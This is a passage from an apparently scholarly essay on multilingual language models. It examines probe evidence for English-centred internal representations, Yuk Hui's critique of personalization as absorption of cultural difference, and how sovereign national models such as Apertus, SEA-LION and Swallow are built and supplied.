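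That conclusion may be too strong. These models have read far more English than Dutch, so English sentences may give a cleaner estimate of a concept that both languages share. The experiment shows that English has a privileged position, but not that the model's concept of love is English.

### Probes that disagree

A more basic problem is that probes can disagree about which language a model's hidden states belong to. In *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026) applied three probes to the same hidden states and got three different answers.

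| Probe | How it assigns a language | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|
| Raw logit lens | Applies the output layer directly to a middle layer | Toward languages whose words are easiest to reach, often English |
| Tuned lens | First adjusts the state to resemble the final one, then applies the output layer | Toward the language of the final answer |
| Statistical clusters | Checks which language's typical hidden states the new one most resembles | Toward the language of the prompt |

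On exam questions in ten non-English languages, the raw logit lens gave English much more probability than the other two probes did. The gap was especially large in moderately multilingual models such as Llama 3.1, where the lens showed a strong English presence in layers that the cluster method already assigned to the question's language.

The raw lens may well overstate English, but the other probes could equally understate it. Wendler and colleagues had avoided the tuned lens because researchers train it to predict the model's final answer, so it tends to hide any use of English in the intermediate layers. Bayazit and colleagues accept that they can't say which probe is right, since nobody has an independent record of a hidden state's language.

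The probes give more similar estimates of how much English there is in Apertus, a model that its developers trained to be highly multilingual. On average, both the logit lens and the cluster method assigned English little probability in its later layers, although they often identified different languages as dominant. When Apertus translated between two languages other than English, the target language also became dominant earlier than in Llama 2, which kept assigning English words a high probability. Some of Apertus's hidden states resembled those of a third language, but that language was almost never English. Multilingual models therefore do not necessarily work through English. The models in this comparison had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, so larger ones might behave differently.

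*Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) gives some support to the older view. Activation patching and the logit lens both indicate that the model it studies defaults to English and other well-resourced Latin-script languages in its middle layers. In translation from English into Norwegian, the probability of common English function words rose from about 1% at layer 16 to 47% at layer 22, then fell to 3% by layer 33. Patching is better evidence than the logit lens because it lets researchers change the model's computation and observe the effect. But the source text in this example was English, so some English in the middle layers is to be expected.

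These results make it likely that models trained mostly on English lean toward English internally. They don't support a single figure for how much, so anyone citing a result such as "71% of the words went through English" has to name both the model and the probe.

### Models trained on Japanese or Chinese

If English has its internal role because of the training data, other languages should be able to take that role. *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (Zhong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) compared three models of the same size. Only 0.1% of Llama 2's training data was Japanese. Swallow is Llama 2 after continued pretraining on text that was 90% Japanese. LLM-jp was trained from the beginning on equal amounts of Japanese and English.

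When the task was in Japanese, the logit lens showed English in the middle layers of Llama 2, a mixture of English and Japanese in Swallow, and mainly Japanese in LLM-jp. LLM-jp's middle layers leaned toward English when the answer was in French and toward Japanese when it was in Chinese. *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* suggests that the model uses whichever of its two main languages, English or Japanese, is closer to the target language.

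*The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (2024) reports a full reversal in a model trained mostly on Chinese, whose middle layers were closer to Chinese when it processed English text. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) describes a model built to reason in Japanese whose early layers decode mostly to Japanese, even for questions in English. The paper treats the lens as only suggestive evidence, which seems right given how much the probes can disagree.

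A developer's nationality is a poor guide to its model's internal language. *LINGUAMAP* (Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues, 2026) found a lasting English bias in the middle layers of Alibaba's Qwen-3-32B when it answered questions in Spanish, French, Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. It found no such bias in Bloom, an older multilingual model. But Bloom did very poorly on the tasks, solving fewer than 1% of the mathematics problems, so the lack of an English bias is not a sign of quality. Qwen doesn't seem to need English, since in *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026), two Qwen models solved mathematics problems at least about as well when they wrote out their reasoning in Chinese as in English.

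Regional models can have the same English phase. *OpenSeal* (2026) presents a model for Southeast Asian languages and finds that the model's middle layers still favour English when it fills in missing Chinese words.

Swallow's mixture shows that continued pretraining can change a model's internal processing, which counts against the crudest version of the reskinning charge, that local training affects only the final choice of words. But the change has limits. In *Multilinguality of Large Language Models From a Structural Perspective*, Sakajo, Sakai and colleagues (2026) measured how a newer Swallow model, based on Qwen, arranges the tokens of a sentence relative to one another. Further training on Japanese had changed the arrangement of Japanese sentences more than that of sentences in other languages, while the distances between languages stayed about the same.

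### From English-like states to English concepts

These findings are about hidden states, not culture. Using them to support a worry about Western dominance requires separate evidence for each of three claims: that English-like states contain English concepts, that English concepts bring Western values with them, and that models with Western values amount to one universal technical system.

The best evidence for English concepts comes from a single question. Zhong and colleagues asked the three models, in Japanese, which month the Japanese school year starts in. The answer is April, but Llama 2's middle layers favoured September, when American schools start, and April appeared only in the later layers. September appeared in just one layer of Swallow and in none of LLM-jp's. So middle layers that lean towards English can contain American content as well as English words. But this is one example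 about a fact, and Llama 2 still reached the right answer.

Another result from the same work counts against the claim. The researchers took 30 pairs of English and Japanese words with the same meaning and calculated the average change in Swallow's hidden states between layer 26 and the final layer. Adding this average to a layer-26 state was enough to turn the English word into the Japanese one. The change was concentrated in a few dimensions. If language occupies only those dimensions and meaning occupies the rest, a state that decodes to an English word may represent a concept with only a small English-specific component.

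Most of these experiments use words like "flower", "book" and "lemon", for which a shared concept is most plausible. A harder test would use words like *hyo*. Dumas and colleagues have already inserted an averaged hidden state into a model's calculation and had the model write a definition from it. Other researchers could do the same with states from several layers, taken from Korean sentences about *hyo*, and ask Korean speakers whether the definitions describe *hyo* or something closer to obedience. If the definitions got worse in exactly the layers where English was strongest, that would be good evidence that the model was using an English concept. If they stayed accurate throughout, that would suggest the English lean is harmless, at least for that word.

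It is also unclear how much the internal language affects a model's answers. *Do LLMs Need to Think in One Language?* (2025) describes an attempt to disrupt the internal language by adding long passages in other languages to the prompt. Accuracy did not consistently fall as the internal language became less stable. But even with the least added text, two of the three models failed almost all of the Japanese and Chinese questions about geography and culture, so their accuracy on those questions could not fall much further.

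### From concepts to values

Schut and colleagues say that an English-centred model may be prone to Western bias, but they did not test this. Wendler and colleagues likewise left the effect on behaviour to later research.

There are good reasons to doubt that English concepts bring Western values with them. Every day, people in India, Nigeria and Singapore argue in English that children have duties to their parents. A model's values can also change while its weights stay the same. In Jeripity Venkata's audit, the words "I am from Mexico" made the advice noticeably less individualist, so whatever language the middle layers favoured did not determine the answer.

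Wightman and colleagues found a Western slant in models' survey answers, but this doesn't show that working internally in English causes it. A large share of English text in the training data could separately produce both the English-like hidden states and the Western opinions, since Americans and Europeans wrote much of that text. Annotators' preferences could add to the slant later in training. In that case, the slant would remain even if the models stopped working internally in English.

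Separating the effect of language from that of content would take a training experiment. Researchers could train four small models on the same collection of writing about families, two mostly on texts that praise children who stay with their parents and two mostly on texts that praise children who leave. Within each pair, one model would be trained mostly in English and the other mostly on Korean translations. All four would then give advice in Korean on the eldest child's dilemma. The language of a model's middle layers would matter for values if both English-trained models leaned toward leaving, but not if the advice depended only on the opinions in the training texts. The experiment's weak point is translation, because a translator can introduce the assumptions it is supposed to exclude.

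An experiment on an existing model would take fewer resources. Researchers could shift its middle layers from English toward Korean, using an average difference like the one from Swallow, and see whether the advice changed. They would have to compare the effect with that of a random shift of the same size, since almost any large disturbance can change a model's answers.

The easiest test is to change the language of the reasoning that many recent models write out before they answer. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to do this by inserting a translated version of "Okay, the user is asking" at the start of the reasoning, which the model then continues in that language. Anyone could ask the eldest child's question in Korean many times, with the written reasoning in English half the time and in Korean the other half, and compare the verdicts.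 The result would apply only to written reasoning, because a model that writes its reasoning in Korean may still have English-like internal states.

### From values to one technical system

Even if all these experiments showed that English-like states push models toward Western values, it would not follow that the models belong to one universal technical system in the sense Hui rejects. That depends on what people think the technology is for. The mediation centre could run a model whose middle layers are thoroughly English and still keep its own purpose.

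A model that works internally in a language other than English doesn't necessarily have a different objective either. LLM-jp's middle layers contain mainly Japanese when it works in Japanese, but its developers trained it to predict the next token, as Meta did with Llama 2. Among the five levels of difference, a model's internal language belongs with data and weights. Changing it can matter to users without changing the objective or the institution that runs the model.

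The strongest evidence for a common system comes from a model trained without English. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained small models on various mixtures of five languages, and one on equal amounts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese. They then measured how evenly each internal feature responded across the languages. In every 12-layer model, the early and late layers were more specific to particular languages, while the middle layers were widely shared. The model trained without English had the same pattern. The researchers conclude that the sharing in the middle layers comes from the architecture rather than from the dominance of any one language.

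Zhang, Yu and colleagues found something similar for grammar. The English and Chinese models they studied tend to use the same internal circuits where the two languages work the same way.

This fits Leroi-Gourhan's distinction between technical tendencies and technical facts well. A shared middle seems to be a technical tendency, which appears wherever developers train a deep enough network on several languages. The language closest to that middle is a technical fact, which depends on local circumstances, as the design of a wheel's spokes does. Hui could reply that the tendency holds only for people who have already decided to build next-token predictors. Probing the models in these studies can't test that reply, because they all come from that decision.

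## Personalization and cultural steering as absorption of difference

Systems that begin from the same decision can still change a great deal through use, and many chatbots now adjust to the person or country they serve. Hui's work on recursion gives a reason to doubt that this answers the complaint that they all belong to one technology, because a system that adjusts to everyone may simply extend its reach.

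### Recursion

In his 2019 book *Recursivity and Contingency*, Hui distinguishes mechanical systems from recursive ones. In a mechanical watch, each part drives the next, so one broken gear stops the whole watch. A recursive system keeps returning to its own state and adjusting it. Hui told Lovink (2019), in *Cybernetics for the Twenty-First Century*, that recursion resembles a spiral, because every loop differs from the last as the process moves toward an end. He uses "contingency" to mean unexpected events, which can wreck a mechanical system but which a recursive system needs to develop. Hui says that living organisms absorb contingency and make it valuable, and that machine learning can too.

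Hui (2024), in *Cybernetics for the 21st Century*, takes an example from the French philosopher Gilbert Simondon. The Guimbal turbine uses a river both to drive its engine and to cool it. A stronger current turns the turbine faster and produces more heat, but it also carries more heat away. The river, though outside the machine, has become part of how it regulates itself. Hui objects that cybernetics, the science of feedback and control, reduces the surroundings to this function. People also fish in a river and bury their dead there, but these uses don't affect the turbine. He compares cybernetic thinking to Hegel's logic, which turns opposition into a larger unity, and writes that it "aims to absorb the other into itself".

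Lee warns against treating every loop in computing as the same process. A company may train a chatbot on what users said to it, but the company decides to do this, and the model does not transform itself.

### From one choice to an update

Suppose the eldest child in Seoul uses a chatbot that learns from its users' choices. The chatbot offers two replies, one in favour of staying with the parents and one in favour of leaving, and the child picks the first. The company now needs an estimate of what this user likes. A simple version gives reply y the following score for user u:

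r_u(y) = q(y) + w_u · d(y)

Here q(y) is the reply's general quality, and d(y) runs from −1 for a reply that favours leaving to 1 for one that favours staying. The number w_u stands for what the system has learned about the user.

If the replies are equally good and w_u starts at 0, the system predicts a 50% chance that the child will choose "stay". After the child chooses "stay", the training algorithm raises w_u, say to 0.5. The gap between the two scores is now 1, and the predicted chance of the same choice rises to 1/(1 + e^−1), or about 73%. The company then favours replies with high scores. If the child finds them helpful and comes back with another problem, the process repeats with more data.

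A company can also estimate one number for a whole group, such as users in Korea, and apply it to new users. A Korean who would rather leave therefore starts with advice fitted to other Koreans. Some products may keep the weights unchanged and add stored notes about the user to the prompt, which can have much the same effect.

### The absorption argument

Hui's account suggests an argument against personalization, though he does not put it in this form:

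1. The system registers difference only as a signal.
2. The signal improves the system by its existing objective.
3. Those who differ cannot change the objective.

Personalization therefore absorbs difference rather than preserving it. In the example, the child's sense of duty was represented by the number 0.5, while the company still measured success by whether users chose its replies.

Hui thinks the newer kind of control works by treating people as individuals, so the system can't be defended on that ground. Laws and regulations treat people in large numbers and as equals, whereas systems that capture data can treat each person as different from everyone else.

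In a passage that appears in *Lyotard's Brain and/or the Mathematical Universe*, Hui writes that technodiversity affirms "the plurality of systems" and sets limits to any single system that would include everything. By this standard, a million differently tuned assistants from one company would not preserve difference. But absorption does not always harm what is absorbed. English took in thousands of French words, and French survived. Anyone who objects to personalization and cultural steering as absorption therefore also has to show that something is lost.

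### What a choice can reveal

People differ in what they want from a chatbot. The PRISM dataset, which Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues published in 2024, records 8,011 conversations that 1,500 people from 75 countries had with 21 language models. The models' ranking depended partly on whose ratings the researchers counted. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues had 25 people judge each pair of replies to open-ended requests, and the judges often disagreed about which was better.

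However, a choice between two replies can reveal a preference only on points where the replies differ. If both encourage the eldest child to leave, the child can pick the kinder one, and the system learns nothing about duty. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) identifies this as a general problem, because ordinary sampling produces replies so similar that training on people's choices between them fails to teach a model some common preferences. For the paper's dataset, Community Alignment, the researchers deliberately made the replies in each set differ, which makes diverse preferences easier to learn.

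Two thirds of the comparisons in Community Alignment are in languages other than English, and at least ten people annotated each of 2,582 prompts. The median annotator completed 26 conversations, compared with 6 in PRISM, so the data contains more information about each individual. However, a language model wrote the replies, so annotators could not choose a view that the model never expressed.

To measure how similar models' replies are in general, Jiang and colleagues collected 50 replies from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests and used a program to score how close the replies were in meaning. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's replies was above 0.8, where 1 is the maximum. Average similarity between different models' replies ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from Alibaba wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

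Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two answers to the same request will look similar on such a scale. Among pairs of replies that expressed different ideas, 20 to 32% still scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored that high two to three times as often, so part of the effect remains. Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time, and 80.5% of the 750 replies included a river. But neither team put this request to people, many of whom might have said "river" too. Changing the prompt reliably made the replies more varied, so the models can still give less common answers.

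The premise that difference counts only as a signal is weaker when applied to conversation. The child can write, "My parents say they are fine, but they would never ask for help," which gives the chatbot a reason it can use in its next reply. The premise becomes more plausible when the company later turns the conversation into a reward score, because the score may reflect the preference but not the reason for it.

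### Whether difference improves the system

Manev (2026), in *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs*, tried to make a model that receives questions in English answer as it would in German, Spanish or Bulgarian. The model, Gemma 3 12B, often changes its answer with the language when more than one answer is correct, for example on the nationality of someone with two passports. From such cases Manev made a steering vector v, which points from the English answers toward the local ones, and added it to the model's hidden state h with strength α:

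h′ = h + αv

Here a people's way of answering has literally become a signal, with a volume control.

On held-out questions of the same kind, steering brought the answers closer to the local ones in eight of nine comparisons. But the improvement didn't carry over to scenarios from everyday life. Manev wrote 50 multiple-choice scenarios for each language, all in English, each with an option that fitted local customs. The unmodified model chose the local option 32.7% of the time and the steered model 33.3%. Telling the model to take a local person's perspective raised the figure to 86%. This suggests that the model already had much of the relevant knowledge, although a model can also spot the "Bulgarian" option by relying on a stereotype. In one setting, steering with the Bulgarian vector also made answers worse on 182 ordinary factual subjects and better on only 36.

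So absorbing difference does not automatically improve a system. But a company would probably discard that vector and keep the prompt, and this selection makes the second premise plausible. Developers keep the changes that raise their own measure of success, even if they reduce variety. Fine-tuning on survey answers, for example, raised alignment scores but reduced variety.

Soegeng, Sutanto and Nguyen (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Consensus*, provide a clearer example of absorption. They had Llama 3.1 8B answer questions about local life several times in English and several times in the local language. They treated the answer from the more consistent language as correct and used a translation of it as training data for the other language. After training, the model's average score rose from 53.6 to 58.9 on questions in English, but only from 45.7 to 45.9 on questions in local languages.

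Results varied widely around these averages. Scores rose for questions in Spanish about Spain and Mexico, but fell from 28.6 to 25.1 in Sundanese and from 16.6 to 13.4 in Assamese, even though answers to English questions about Assam improved. Soegeng and colleagues attribute the declines to the tiny amount of training data in such languages, so a better mix might prevent them.

The loop can also change the users. Liapis and Panagopoulos (2026), in *Technohybridism*, cite an experiment in which AI writing suggestions moved Indian participants' writing toward Western styles. In another experiment, readers found individual stories more creative when the writers had used ideas from AI, but the stories were more alike. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, describe a cycle in which models favour common patterns,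 users pick these up, and the patterns spread further. If this happens to the eldest child, the next choice will partly reflect preferences the child picked up from the chatbot.

Liapis and Panagopoulos point out that most of the experiments behind this worry cover single sessions or limited samples. The experiments are also mainly evidence against models that give everyone the same suggestions. A tool that had learned an Indian writer's own style might protect it.

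### Who can change the objective

The third premise depends on "objective" meaning the rule that the system should produce replies people prefer, which no number of choices will change. If it meant the reward estimate, the premise would fail, because users change that estimate constantly, as the child did with a single choice.

Paid annotators are in the same position, because others decide what their judgements are for. Hui observes in *ChatGPT, or the Eschatology of Machines* (2023) that low-paid workers in developing countries now do much of this work.

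Collective Constitutional AI is the best-known attempt to give the public a larger role. In 2023, Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project invited about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. Anthropic turned the rules with broad support into a "constitution", a list of principles, and trained a model on it. The model showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's own principles and did about as well on tests of language and mathematics.

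This is a partial counterexample to the third premise, because the participants helped decide what counts as a good reply. But Anthropic designed the process, edited the results and kept control of the product. If participants had wanted an assistant that speaks only when the whole family is present, Anthropic would still have decided whether to build it. Requiring broad support also favors majorities, so someone with an unusual view of family duty might have had no more influence than before.

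A defender of the absorption argument could call this absorption too, since Anthropic learned how to make a better model, but a company's gain does not show that its users lost anything. If every such gain counted as absorption, the argument would be impossible to refute and could not distinguish one adaptation from another, because every successful adaptation benefits somebody's system.

The argument is more useful if it allows for exceptions. Difference could count as preserved if the people who differ can change how the system's success is measured, or can keep part of their lives outside the system and still get by. The mediation centre meets the first condition, although its model is identical to the commercial one. A community that owns its model might meet both conditions, while a menu offering "traditional" or "modern" advice would meet neither.

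### The case for serving users better

Most people who consult a chatbot want good advice and don't want to redesign the chatbot. If personalization helps it understand that the parents are too proud to ask for help, the eldest child is better off, regardless of who controls its objective. Refusing to personalize would not preserve anyone's difference either, because everyone would get the default, which already suits some people much better than others.

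This argument strongly supports letting users ask for a perspective, as steerable pluralism does. Its support is weaker when the system infers the perspective without telling users, because they may not know there is anything to correct.

In a 2024 article, *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalizing the Alignment of Large Language Models to Individuals*, Kirk and colleagues argue that personalization can make models more useful and include people whom the default neglects, but can also invade privacy, encourage dependence, reinforce users' biases and reduce them to a profile. If many people hear mainly what they already think, society may become more polarised. The child in Seoul could soon hear mainly one side. After a second choice of "stay", the same learning rule would put the probability of a third at about 82%, and the case for leaving would appear less and less often, perhaps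 before the child had made up their mind.

Their remedy is to set limits at several levels. Governments would prohibit some behaviour for everyone, companies would add their own restrictions, and users could adjust the rest. Some limits are surely necessary, since a user may want an assistant that helps to harass a neighbour. But users could not change the limits set by governments and companies by using the product or giving feedback, and would need political influence or another supplier instead.

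## How localized and sovereign models are built and who supplies them

Finding another supplier is hard for a single user but easier for a government, which can pay a foreign company each time officials use a model, rent a private copy that runs on approved servers, adapt a model whose weights anyone can download, or train its own. In *Buy versus Build an LLM*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) advise governments on this choice and count both adapting and training as building. Some of them led work on Singapore's SEA-LION or Switzerland's Apertus, so they know the costs first-hand but also have a stake in such projects seeming worthwhile. Neither country requires everyone to use its national model, and both still use commercial models for many purposes.

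### Training from scratch and adapting

The Swiss language model Apertus began when researchers wanted to know whether Alps, the country's new publicly funded supercomputer, could train a large language model. The project's technical report, *Apertus* (2025), reports that Alps has 10,752 Nvidia GH200 chips. Two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, developed the model with CSCS, the national supercomputing centre that runs Alps. According to EPFL's announcement, *Apertus*, CSCS contributed more than 10 million hours of chip time, and the ETH Board, which oversees the universities, provided funding.

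The team could have started from Llama's weights but wanted control over the training data. It used only public text and excluded pages whose owners refused to let AI developers use them, including, where possible, pages whose owners refused after the text was collected. Heise's *Apertus tested* lists the main sources as FineWeb, StarCoder and FineMath, which are open collections of web text, program code and mathematics. The larger of the two main models, with 70 billion parameters, has now been trained on 17 trillion tokens. According to the system prompt in LM Studio's *apertus v1.5*, 60% of the text is English, so even a Swiss model trained from scratch has learned mostly from English.

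AI Singapore, a government-funded programme, has taken both routes with SEA-LION, its models for Southeast Asian languages. It trained the first version from scratch on Nvidia chips rented from Amazon, and released it in late 2023. The models were small, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and were meant mainly to teach the team how to build such systems. The team also had little choice but to train from scratch, because the original Llama's licence prohibited commercial use.

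By the second version, companies were releasing better models under looser licences, and the team could not match the data and computing power behind them. It has since taken other developers' models and continued their pretraining on text from the region. The third version reached 70 billion parameters, but the team reduced the fourth to 27 billion because organisations in Southeast Asia found large models too expensive to run. The fourth version is built on Google's Gemma 3, and a sister model is built on Alibaba's Qwen 3.

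Some of the text needed for SEA-LION was not online, so the developers had to interview people to cover rural farming and the lives of migrant workers. Partners in Thailand and Indonesia helped build the data and train the models, and developers in the region have since adapted SEA-LION further.

Training a model from scratch gives a country more control over data but usually changes the architecture very little. Lu and colleagues advise governments to follow proven designs rather than risk new ones. Apertus mostly follows a proven design. It is the same basic kind of network as Llama and is trained to predict the next token, but its activation function (a small formula inside each layer) and training algorithm are less common.

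The two projects differ more from commercial developers in how they define success. The Apertus team wanted to show that a developer could respect data owners and publish everything without making the model much less capable. The Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus v1.5 8B*, which documents the version released in July 2026, lists dozens of tests. Most are international standards, such as MMLU (exam questions) and GSM8K (school mathematics), but the list also includes SwitzerlandQA, which tests knowledge of Switzerland. None of them measures whether the developers respected a website owner's refusal to let their data be used.

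### What local training buys

Adapting an existing model looks like the cheap way to teach it about a country. Sho Takase and Ukyo Honda, of the Japanese company CyberAgent, dispute this in *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*. They compared Japanese models built by both routes on three tests of cultural knowledge. For each model they calculated the computing power spent on Japanese, C, by multiplying its number of parameters by the number of Japanese tokens in its training, including those in the base model's training. Average scores roughly followed

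score ≈ a + b log C

where a and b are constants. Each doubling of C therefore adds about the same number of points, and by their analysis it doesn't matter whether the computing went into a new model or an old one.

A recent version of Swallow, made by training Llama 3.1 8B on another 210 billion Japanese tokens, scored 58.3 on one of the tests, compared with 30.7 for Llama itself. Sarashina, a model with only 3 billion parameters that the Japanese company SB Intuitions trained from scratch, scored 52.0. Takase and Honda estimate that Sarashina's training data was 74% English and 21% Japanese. The Japanese portion came to about 2.3 trillion tokens, while Swallow and its base model together were trained on fewer than half a trillion Japanese tokens.

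The trend is loose, however, accounting for 57% of the variation in scores among the models, none of which had more than 32 billion parameters. Swallow did better than the trend would suggest. By Takase and Honda's measure, its training used little more than half as much computing on Japanese text as Sarashina's, yet it averaged about 70 on the three tests and Sarashina about 67. Better text or better fine-tuning could explain the difference, but the comparison doesn't rule out that adapting a good model is more efficient.

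Even if both routes are equally efficient, adapting Llama costs a government less than training a model from scratch, because Meta has already paid for the Japanese and everything else Llama learned. Takase and Honda found that performance on mathematics and general exams in Japanese depends on total training computing, most of which goes into English. A government that adapts an existing model doesn't have to pay for that computing.

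Adaptation can also damage a model. One Japanese company's version of Qwen 2.5 solved only 32.8% of a set of mathematics problems in Japanese, down from 76% before the adaptation. When examples prompted it to reason in English, it solved 83.2% of the same problems. The model had apparently kept its mathematical ability but become much worse at using it in Japanese.

Local data also seems to help in French. In *MSQA*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) used local sources to write questions in 11 languages about topics such as history, customs and figures of speech. CroissantLLM, a small model trained on equal parts French and English, answered 11 of the 84 French questions correctly (13.1%), compared with 3 (3.6%) for a Qwen3 model of the same size. The sample is small, and Chen and colleagues describe the result as evidence of a trend, not as a controlled experiment.

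Both scores are far below the 79.7 that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro got on the same questions by a closely related measure. Local data can give a model an advantage over others of its size, but a very large general model may still answer questions about the country more accurately than any model the country can afford to train.

Training from scratch does not guarantee local knowledge either. In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026), a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored between 0.73 and 0.83 on French trivia, depending on the historical period, while the Apertus model of the same size scored between 0.53 and 0.68. Apertus is Swiss, and although French is an official language of Switzerland, questions about France are not quite a fair test of it. The 8-billion-parameter Apertus also did about as well as the 70-billion-parameter version, which suggests that something other than missing knowledge,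 perhaps the fine-tuning or the test's format, lowered the larger model's scores.

### The suppliers behind a national model

A government can control a model's weights and still depend on other countries for almost everything needed to make the next one. In *AI Compute Sovereignty*, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu distinguish three possible meanings of "compute sovereignty": having AI data centres on a country's territory, having domestic companies own them, and having domestic companies supply their chips.

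ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that nine large cloud companies from the United States, China and Europe had AI chips in 132 clusters of data centres in 33 countries. Brazil was the only South American country with any, and South Africa the only African one. Only the United States, China and a handful of European countries met the test of domestic ownership. Most of the chips came from Nvidia, and factories in Taiwan made the vast majority of them. The count leaves out smaller cloud companies and research machines like Alps, so some countries have more capacity of their own than it shows.

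Apertus is one of the most independent national models, but foreign suppliers appear at most layers:

| Layer | Supplier for Apertus |
|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, United States |
| Chip fabrication | TSMC, Taiwan |
| Computer | HPE, United States, built it; CSCS, Switzerland, runs it |
| Training framework | The Swiss team's modified copy of Nvidia's Megatron-LM |
| Base model | None for version 1; version 1.5 builds on version 1 |
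| Benchmarks | Mostly international tests, many of them American, plus SwitzerlandQA |

The dependence on suppliers extends to expertise. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) thanks engineers from HPE and Nvidia for help that was "instrumental" to the project's success. The Megatron code, unlike the chips, is open, so nobody can easily withdraw it.

If every foreign supplier cut Switzerland off, CSCS could keep running Apertus because it has the weights and the computer to run them on. It would have trouble once the chips wore out or became too outdated. A model built on another developer's weights also depends on that developer for new versions, and Google, for example, could stop releasing them for Gemma. AI Singapore has reduced this risk by using base models from more than one company.

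Avoiding Nvidia doesn't remove the dependence on American chip companies or on TSMC. Developers in the United Arab Emirates trained the Arabic model Jais on chips from Cerebras, a smaller rival, but Cerebras is also American and TSMC makes its chips.

*The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) describes how companies respond to the demand for independence by selling "sovereign" data centres, clouds and language models. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* surveyed such products from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI. These products can give a government more control over where its data stays and where a model runs, but they often change how it depends on foreign companies rather than reduce that dependence. For example, a ministry that buys a sovereign cloud may have less reason to worry about who can read its files, but may need a foreign company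 to repair its servers.

Benchmarks are the easiest layer to replace. Takase and Honda point out that developers usually write reasoning tests in English and then translate them, and that MMLU includes questions on US history and US law. A Japanese team that uses such tests to choose between versions of a model is partly selecting for knowledge of the United States. Writing new tests doesn't require a chip factory, and nine students wrote the Portuguese test that showed the effect of local training much more clearly than an adapted international one. A national test of facts wouldn't give a model a new purpose, but a government that can't design chips can at least decide what its developers should count as a good answer.

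### China's separate supply chain

China is the best test of whether a country with its own suppliers ends up with different technology. In the Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia's *Q&A with Hao Chen*, Chen, a Harvard research fellow, says that domestic companies had less than 10% of China's AI chip market before the United States restricted exports in 2022, and nearly 50% three years later. According to Chen, the restrictions slowed China's leading laboratories but also convinced Chinese companies that they had to build their own chips and software. DeepSeek has optimised its V4 model for Huawei's Ascend chips, and Chen says it did not train the model on Nvidia hardware.

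The Chinese supply chain is still much smaller. Nvidia has roughly 80% of the world market for AI chips, though estimates vary. Huawei leads in China but has only a small share globally.

Chinese developers may also depend on American models through distillation. A developer sends a stronger model many questions, collects the replies, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This can transfer skills much more cheaply than training on raw text, but it can also transfer the stronger model's habits. If an American model nearly always advises an eldest child to take a job abroad, a Chinese model trained on its replies may well do the same, even if it runs on Chinese chips.

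American companies, including OpenAI, have accused DeepSeek of distilling their models. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using distillation to build competing models, but the technique is common and not illegal in itself. It is unclear how much Chinese developers have benefited from it.

Distillation matters for smaller countries too. SEA-LION's developers used some synthetic data, which is text generated by a program. They found it efficient but couldn't trust it without checking it by hand. A team that skipped this check could end up with a local-language model that gives foreign advice.

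### A different technology or a second copy

Chinese models differ from others in what they know. On Chen, Huang and colleagues' questions in Chinese, a version of ByteDance's Doubao scored 55.7 and GPT-5.5 scored 44.5. Gemini did slightly better than Doubao in Chinese, and GPT-5.5 did better than Doubao overall across the 11 languages. The comparison is not entirely independent, because some of the researchers work for ByteDance and they used Doubao to help judge how difficult the questions were. Differences in this kind of local knowledge lie in the models' data and weights.

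Takase and Honda estimated that the training data for Alibaba's Qwen 3 was 73% English and 23% Chinese, based on the languages the model produced when generating random text. For models with known training data, this method ranked the languages in roughly the right order, but the exact percentages may be off. Chinese developers use the same basic architecture as American ones, train on the same next-token objective, and compete on many of the same benchmarks.

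The clearest differences are in institutions. Hao Chen describes a Chinese strategy that puts more weight on getting AI into factories and offices than on building the most capable model. The central government sets targets for industries as specific as shipbuilding and textiles, local governments carry them out, and state investors fund firms that apply AI. An American company that sells chatbot subscriptions faces quite different pressures.

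But the strategy still aims to raise productivity, and Hui's remark about 5G applies to it. Chen traces Chinese officials' confidence in technology to the May Fourth Movement of 1919, whose supporters wanted to modernise the country through "Mr. Science" and "Mr. Democracy". If Chen is right, the idea of progress behind the strategy came from reformers who were trying to break with Chinese tradition. By Hui's standard, China has so far reproduced the technology with its own suppliers without developing a second cosmotechnics.

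That could change. Engineers who have to work with weaker chips may find designs that those with enough Nvidia chips would have no reason to look for, though Hui would want to know what the new designs were for.

Apertus is almost the reverse case. It runs on American chips, but its developers gave up useful training data because the owners objected, and publish the data, the code and the principles behind the model's answers. They have changed part of what counts as success without changing the hardware. This is still far from cosmotechnics, since respect for data owners fits easily into European law and does not concern anyone's place in a cosmic order. But the case suggests that a country can have its own suppliers without having its own purposes, and the other way round.

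### Bargaining power and public service

Bargaining power is one good reason a government may want its own model, even if the model adds nothing to technodiversity. A foreign supplier can raise its prices, change how a model handles national history, or suspend the service. Lu and colleagues argue that a domestic model strengthens a country's bargaining position with such suppliers even if it never comes close to the best models, as long as it is good enough for the government to tolerate switching to it.

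Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty* makes a similar case for countries that can't afford a full supply chain. It proposes that they control a deliberately small amount of computing power, above all by pooling it, so that they can reverse their dependence on suppliers if necessary. Without this capacity, suppliers could ignore their rules when it mattered most.

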